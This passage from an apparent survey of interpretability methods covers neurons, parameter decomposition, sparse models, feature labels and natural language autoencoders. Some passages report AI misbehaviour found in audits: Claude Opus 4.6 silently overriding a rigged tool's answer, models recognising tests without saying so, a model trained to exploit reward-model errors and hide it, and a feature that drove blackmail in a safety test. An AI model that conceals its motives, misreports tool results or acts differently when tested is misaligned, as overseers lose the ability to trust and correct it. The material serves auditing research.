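Superposition also suggests that smaller networks should be harder to interpret, since they have fewer neurons to represent concepts with. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have a single neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds. But InceptionV1 may be an easy case, because it sorts images into about a thousand categories and has about a thousand neurons in its last layer. A language model probably needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons in any one layer.

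Cammarata also reinterprets the two best-known examples from *Zoom In*. In the first, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. He reports that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. The second is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now attributes its behaviour to a V shape that they share. This contradicts Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 had ruled out a shared quality of this kind. A simple test would be to show the network pictures of a plain V, and of cats and cars without one.

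Many neurons still respond to several things. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one job and then extends it to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its meanings are related through its history, though someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. Superposition would instead put unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely interfere.

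The weakness of this explanation is that people can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts after the fact. It is more convincing when the links appear in the right order during training, and Cammarata says they do wherever he has looked. Another useful check would be to give judges meanings taken from two different neurons and see how often they find an equally plausible chain.

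### How many neurons have one job?

In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can mean different things. Cammarata therefore counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Counting neurons instead of poles would give a lower figure. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would still have two different jobs overall.

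The figures from 2023 that Cammarata cites are far lower. Researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not show how much cleaner networks have become. Running the 2026 tools on the 2023 models would separate the effect of better tools from the effect of newer models.

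The percentages also depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and on the steam engines of the period. Suppose passages about the ship produce activations of at least 5 and other voyages produce about 2. The neuron then appears to respond to one subject if the threshold is 4, but two if it is 1. A percentile cutoff can give a different answer. If the neuron is active on 1,000 passages and only the strongest 20 concern the ship, the top 2% are all about the ship, while the top 10% are mostly about other voyages.

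Researchers also have to decide what counts as one job, such as whether detecting closely related idioms in two languages is one job or two. Their tools can also mislead them. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text. Someone then noticed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was the next word. When Cammarata examined smaller sets of neurons more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He treats all of these numbers as rough guides, and thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than the score.

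*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tries to avoid part of this problem by testing which activations a model depends on. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons to zero for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

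The 2.9% rise in loss is small, but it shows that the discarded activations contributed something to the model's predictions. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the earlier illustration, the rise is equivalent to training the model with about 56% of the compute. That is still better than the 10% estimated for GPT-4's dictionary, especially since the pruning affected every layer and the dictionary affected only one.

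Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they took part in, so two dissimilar texts fall in the same group if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Automatically written descriptions could be used to distinguish passages a neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

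A neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts when judged by its inputs can look coherent when grouped by its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions, which matters more for describing the neuron in general than for explaining a single output.

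### Why clean neurons might not be enough

The neuron results are more convincing for a single neuron than for a whole network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's pruning test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token if loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In each of the four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, because they have so many more in total.

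| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that were active fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone explaining one prediction of the largest model would have to consider 286,000 active neurons. Nobody could read an explanation that long, although a few of those neurons might matter much more than the others for any one question.

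The design of Goodfire's test also made the model look sparser than it is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left that one untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. It is unknown whether the same is true of the model Goodfire tested.

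Another objection concerns the texts on which researchers judge neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a blogger who writes as testingthewaters points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, which ordinary text may rarely trigger. The post proposes testing neurons on several less ordinary kinds of text:

- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt
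- random words strung together
- rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that companies emphasise in training
- malicious prompts and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards

Some neurons have meanings that appear only rarely. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron that represents Colorado and, rarely, tornadoes. In a sample too small to include the tornado cases, the neuron would seem to represent only Colorado, and a safety team might care most about the meanings that almost never appear.

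Other researchers questioned how much the essay changes, including three whom *Media Monitor* quotes at second hand. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, given how little anyone understands of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

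Shone and Dunlap partly address the question of combinations. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers could relate neurons in different layers without learning a new set of directions for each layer. If these findings hold for behaviours more complicated than recalling a fact, researchers could describe related neurons as a group, which would make the large number of neurons less of an obstacle.

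### Splitting the weights

Neurons exist only in the MLPs, so even a complete account of them would leave out the attention heads. It would also describe activations without explaining how the weights produce them. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any particular input.

In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced, a weight matrix W becomes

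W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ outputs the direction u, scaled by how strongly its input points in the direction v. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate overlapping computations.

In the triangle example from the first section, the matrix W stores the three features as the arrows w₁, w₂ and w₃, which are its columns. One way to split W is to make each column a separate piece. When only the first feature is present, the other two pieces multiply zeros, so removing either or both changes nothing. Splitting W into its two rows would also give pieces that add up to W, but the second and third features would each need both pieces. The split by columns needs fewer pieces per input, so it scores better under the method.

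In a real network nobody can see which pieces an input needs, so Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate this. It gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. They then multiply the piece by some number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink by any amount or disappear. Training rewards low importance values and pieces that few inputs need. It also penalizes any change in the model's output, both when the multipliers are random and when an optimizer chooses them to change the output as much as possible.

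A test that requires unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination is stricter than one that only removes them all at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would count as unneeded if they were only removed together. Removing just one changes the score by 5, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

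The same demand discourages the kind of splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. For example, a computation that copies any input in a plane could be split into three pieces, each reading and writing one of the triangle's arrows, with only one piece counted as important at a time. For the input w₁, the first piece alone gives exactly the right answer. If the second piece is switched on as well, the output becomes w₁ − 0.5w₂, which points in the wrong direction, and with all three it is 1.5 times too long. Training keeps switching "unimportant" pieces on, so these errors show up.

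Two earlier versions of the method, both from 2025, recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. Some of these mechanisms work on features in superposition, need more than one dimension, or don't match any single neuron, head or layer. Another group used the approach to find induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, in a small transformer trained for that task.

Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the method up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each position in the text. When the researchers doubled and quadrupled the number of available pieces, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For the transcoders they trained on the same model, the number in use grew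 roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones remain. The last column below shows when in training the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
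| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row comes closest to an explanation a person could use, since it keeps only the parts the method selects as relevant. The 12% figure is slightly better than the 10% for GPT-4's dictionary, and it covers almost the whole model instead of one layer. The comparison is loose, though, because the two models differ enormously in size and may also differ in how efficiently they used their training compute.

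The method did much worse in tests with the worst combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces. After an optimizer searched for a harmful combination for 20 steps, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means identical. The divergence rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. So pieces classed as unimportant can still ruin the output in a carefully chosen combination. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but nobody has established how much is enough.

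The attention results are the strongest reason to pursue the method. Researchers had usually treated each attention head as one part, and this model has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. Other heads in the same layer also attend to it, but less. The decomposition found one query piece and one key piece, both spread over several heads, whose interaction is strongest for nearby tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Analyzing one head at a time would have wrongly split this computation.

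Another problem is that some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it, as a neuron's two poles can. Parameter decomposition also had mixed results against transcoders. With each method's usual training, it reproduced the model better for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on tests that differed from their training.

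The model has 12,288 neurons, more than the number of pieces in use in its MLPs and attention layers combined. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives the low number of pieces in the MLPs as one reason to think that neurons in a typical transformer are not in superposition. She still expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs much more compression because it has only 768 numbers at each position in this model. That would reconcile Cammarata's results with those of Elhage and colleagues, whose toy networks had to compress features through a similar bottleneck.

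A crowded residual stream still makes weights hard to read. In the triangle, any part that reads the first feature's arrow has a connection of −0.5 from any part that writes the second's, even if the two features never occur together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. A researcher who read the large weights as a wiring diagram would therefore include many connections that do nothing useful.

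### Training networks with fewer connections

Another option is to train a network to have few connections. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a network has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

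To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote simple tasks and, for each one, removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still performed the task well. They replaced each removed part with its average activation. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and a person can check every step of the circuit that does this. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

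For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need far more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are designed for matrices full of nonzero numbers, so a company is unlikely to train its best model this way. The method could still help researchers understand existing models if a sparse network uses the same algorithms as an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues report preliminary work on linking the two.

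### An experiment to choose between them

Researchers have studied neurons in models with trillions of parameters, but they have applied parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training only to models with up to tens of millions. So far they have also used different tests for each approach. A fair comparison would start with two transformers trained on the same text to the same loss, one ordinary and one weight-sparse. Three teams would explain the ordinary model, one using its neurons and attention heads, one using pieces of its weights, and one using a dictionary of features. A fourth team would explain the sparse model using its remaining connections. All four would explain the same behaviours in the same number of words.

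The teams would then use their explanations to predict what their model does in situations they have not seen. Half of the tests could use new prompts, including the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. The other half could replace the whole residual stream at one position with the stream from a different prompt, which would not favour any team's choice of parts. A fifth team would make the same predictions after seeing thousands of the models' outputs but no explanation. Comparing its results with the other teams' would show how much of their success comes from knowing the mechanisms.

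If the neuron team predicted as well as the others, there would be little reason to train a decomposition. If the weights team did better, mainly on behaviours that depend on attention, its extra work would be justified for those behaviours. If only the explanation of the sparse model succeeded, the obstacle would lie in ordinary networks themselves, and developers would have to decide whether a readable model is worth its drawbacks. The best method may also differ between parts of the network. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need one method for the residual stream, another for attention and perhaps nothing new for the MLPs. The experiment would have to run at several model sizes, because the number of active neurons grows with scale and a method that works best on a small model might produce unreadable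 explanations of a large one.

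## Saying in words what a part or an activation represents

Researchers have to say what each part represents, whichever parts they choose. Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so language models now write most of the descriptions. Some descriptions are short labels for a single neuron or feature, based on many texts that activate it. Others are paragraphs about all the activations at one position in one text.

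### Labels for neurons and features

To label a feature, researchers run the network over a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "chess". To test the label, the researchers give it to a second model along with new passages. In one version of the test, the second model predicts which passages activate the feature. In another, it predicts how strong each activation will be, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

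Suppose that a feature behaves like this on 10,000 new passages:

| Subject of the passage | Passages | Activation | Fits the label "chess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, in detail | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Chess, in passing | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Chess, in other contexts | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| First moves in negotiations and elections | 350 | 1 | No |
| Everything else | 9,490 | 0 | No |

The feature's strongest activations all come from passages about chess, so a model that reads only those passages will label the feature "chess". Of the 160 passages that fit this label, 150 activate the feature, so the label's precision is 94%. Of the 500 passages that activate the feature, 150 fit the label, so its recall is 30%. The label fits the strong activations but misses most of the weak ones, and "opening moves in a contest" would be closer.

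A correlation score would hide this error, because it depends mostly on a few strong activations. If the second model predicted the exact activation for every chess passage and zero for everything else, the correlation would be 0.97. A label that is too broad, such as "contests", has the opposite problem. It might fit 2,000 passages, including all 500 that activate the feature, which would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 25%. A fair test therefore reports both precision and recall, and uses passages from the whole range of activations. It also needs near misses, such as passages about draughts, which are rare in random text.

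If a feature's label has low precision, anyone who uses the feature as a detector will miss some cases. The "starts with S" feature, for example, stayed at zero for "short". Low recall leads to false alarms. Someone who saw the feature in the table activate during a trade negotiation might conclude that the model was representing chess.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only the inputs that activate a feature, not its effect on the output. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a note that Anthropic published in May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both activated on the word "green". The features had similar top examples, and both directly raised the scores of tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed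 the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

The second feature's strongest connections led to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. So the researchers asked the model for green's hex code. This time, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the score was 0 if it put the right feature first and 1 if it put it last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

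| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and the output tokens that the feature promotes | 0.446 |
| Examples and the later features that it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top activating examples, the usual basis for labels, were barely better than guessing. The sample was only ten groups, and because the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, labels may do better on ordinary features. But audits often involve choosing between similar features. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to concern desperation, but only one of them made the model resort to blackmail in a safety test when strengthened. That feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

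### How a natural language autoencoder works

A single activation can contain dozens of features, so even an investigator with good labels has many to read and combine. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the whole activation at once. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths.

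An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into text. Its fixed prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with a rescaled copy of h, and the verbalizer generates a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only this text. It keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, and a learned linear function converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ.

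Training aims to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², with activations rescaled to length one. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent because its output changes smoothly with its weights. The verbalizer has to choose particular words, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. For each activation, it writes several explanations, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. If four explanations of one activation led to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the last would become more likely and the first less likely. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

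An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with supervised training. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. One half of the NLA then learned to turn activations into these guesses, and the other half learned to turn the guesses back into activations. After this training, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. In early runs without the supervised training, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

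The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They devised five tests in which they knew some of the information that an activation should contain, and results improved during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs with one another than for showing that NLAs reveal anything new.

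The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens about every token it examines, so running it on an entire transcript is impractical if the transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA text mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the NLA text repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that someone had translated the prompts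 in some training examples but left the answers in the original language, and the researchers later found such examples.

In another case, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, and a rigged tool returned 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence an output, supported this. The text mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

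The researchers could also edit the text to change what the model wrote. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the NLA text at the end of the first line suggested that the model had already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme for the second. The researchers changed the rabbit references in this text to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's residual stream. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although only about half of the attempts worked well.

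The word "mouse" in the edited text might have made the model more likely to output that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and added the resulting direction at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, though neither edited word was a number. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

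The most important use was to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. The researchers examined the explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

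No one can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the rate on all six tests, and steering it away lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

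These checks support comparisons between conditions better than they support the percentages themselves. A transcript counts as test-aware if any of 50 explanations mentions a test, which magnifies small error rates. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware. The method can also miss cases. On one blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant part of a long response.

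### An automated auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it was doing so.

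The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use tools. It succeeded if it showed that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the underlying motive.

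The NLA's advantage disappeared when the auditor could search the documents containing the invented study, because searching alone worked well. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. The explanations from an NLA applied to a later layer included particular habits but not reward models, so choosing the wrong layer could have hidden the motive.

### Asking questions about activations

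Investigators don't choose what an NLA mentions, but they can put specific questions to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. The researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's residual stream at those tokens, after its second layer.

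The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a chatbot's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations. This supervised training needs known answers, whereas an NLA can learn from any activation.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never used it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where models followed hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from these altered models. The best oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks.

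### The Jacobian lens and the "J-space"

An NLA or an oracle is a large neural network, so nobody can easily trace how it arrived at its text. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a simpler calculation, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It produces a list of words. For each word in the vocabulary, it estimates how strongly an activation tends to make the model produce that word, immediately or later.

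The first step is to measure how a small change in the residual stream h at one layer affects the stream at the end of the network, at the same position and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, contains these effects. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer, and then compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here W is the network's final matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the last steps directly to h. It often gives meaningless results in earlier layers, where the network may represent the same concept in a different direction.

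Averaging emphasises effects that a direction has across many contexts over those it has in only one. If a direction raised the score of "rabbit" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 3 in the rest, the effects would average to zero and the lens would show no link between the direction and "rabbit".

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, it output only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

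Each word has a direction in activation space, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a few of these directions together. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the global workspace, from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when many parts of the brain can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The J-space holds only a small share of a model's representations. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

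In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human workspace, but they also discuss limits to the comparison and propose further tests. The writer Erik Hoel is more critical, arguing in the newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* that Anthropic's researchers dropped most of global workspace theory's requirements and kept those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. He also points out that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure.

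The lens only ranks words by a fixed formula, so its output can't contain an invented explanation, but a person still has to decide what "fake" means in context. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

### Why fluent text can be false

Training a natural language autoencoder rewards text that lets the reconstructor recover the activation, whether or not the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Similarly, in an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, "the man drinking a martini" may pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

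Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their own natural language autoencoder (NLA) made many false claims about the input. For example, its text for a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. That NLA explained 61% of the variance in the activations.

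Error rates are higher for the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only the NLA text and asked it to choose the real continuation of the original passage from ten options. They separately checked each claim in the NLA text against the passage.

| Model under study | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
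|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The text can thus be very informative even when most of its claims are wrong. A claim that the passage doesn't support may still be true of the model, since an activation may represent something the passage does not state. Claims that contradict the passage are harder to explain this way. Given a passage with a singer's real name, one NLA produced three different names, all wrong.

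Better reconstruction doesn't solve the problem. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for Claude models. Neither study found the decline in false claims that one might expect if training made the explanations more accurate.

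*How robust are natural language autoencoders* ran a more direct test by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, one starting from Claude's usual guesses and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second's claims were implausible. Even in the first, the share of plausible claims had fallen from 21% to 7.6%. The two may have explained similar amounts of variance because both still quoted the last token correctly and that part of the text contributes most to reconstruction.

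Training removes text that doesn't help reconstruction. In a third NLA, every initial description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps because it took up space without distinguishing one activation from another. But a false claim can remain after training if it varies with the activation.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time to measure how much each affects the reconstruction. For a released NLA, the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The test misses many claims that do matter, but even if it caught only 28% of them, the true figure would be about 7%. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on particular facts.

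A reader may also find it hard to choose between a correct description and a slightly altered one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the NLA's reconstructor as a stand-in for the reader. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own description above those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original above a version with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, too few to rule out chance. However, the originals were NLA texts and probably contained errors, so some of these comparisons may have been between two false claims.

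The two halves of an NLA could also develop a private code, in which wrong words carry information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs on small synthetic tasks, but larger NLAs show little sign of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

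The reward can also fail to credit true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the text correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero. The lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the text, so it remains 2, the same as with no text. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy is equally likely to have come from "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right" and earns a reward. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness with a smaller rise in unsupported claims, but it still does not reward truth directly.

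### Text that comes from the verbalizer's own knowledge

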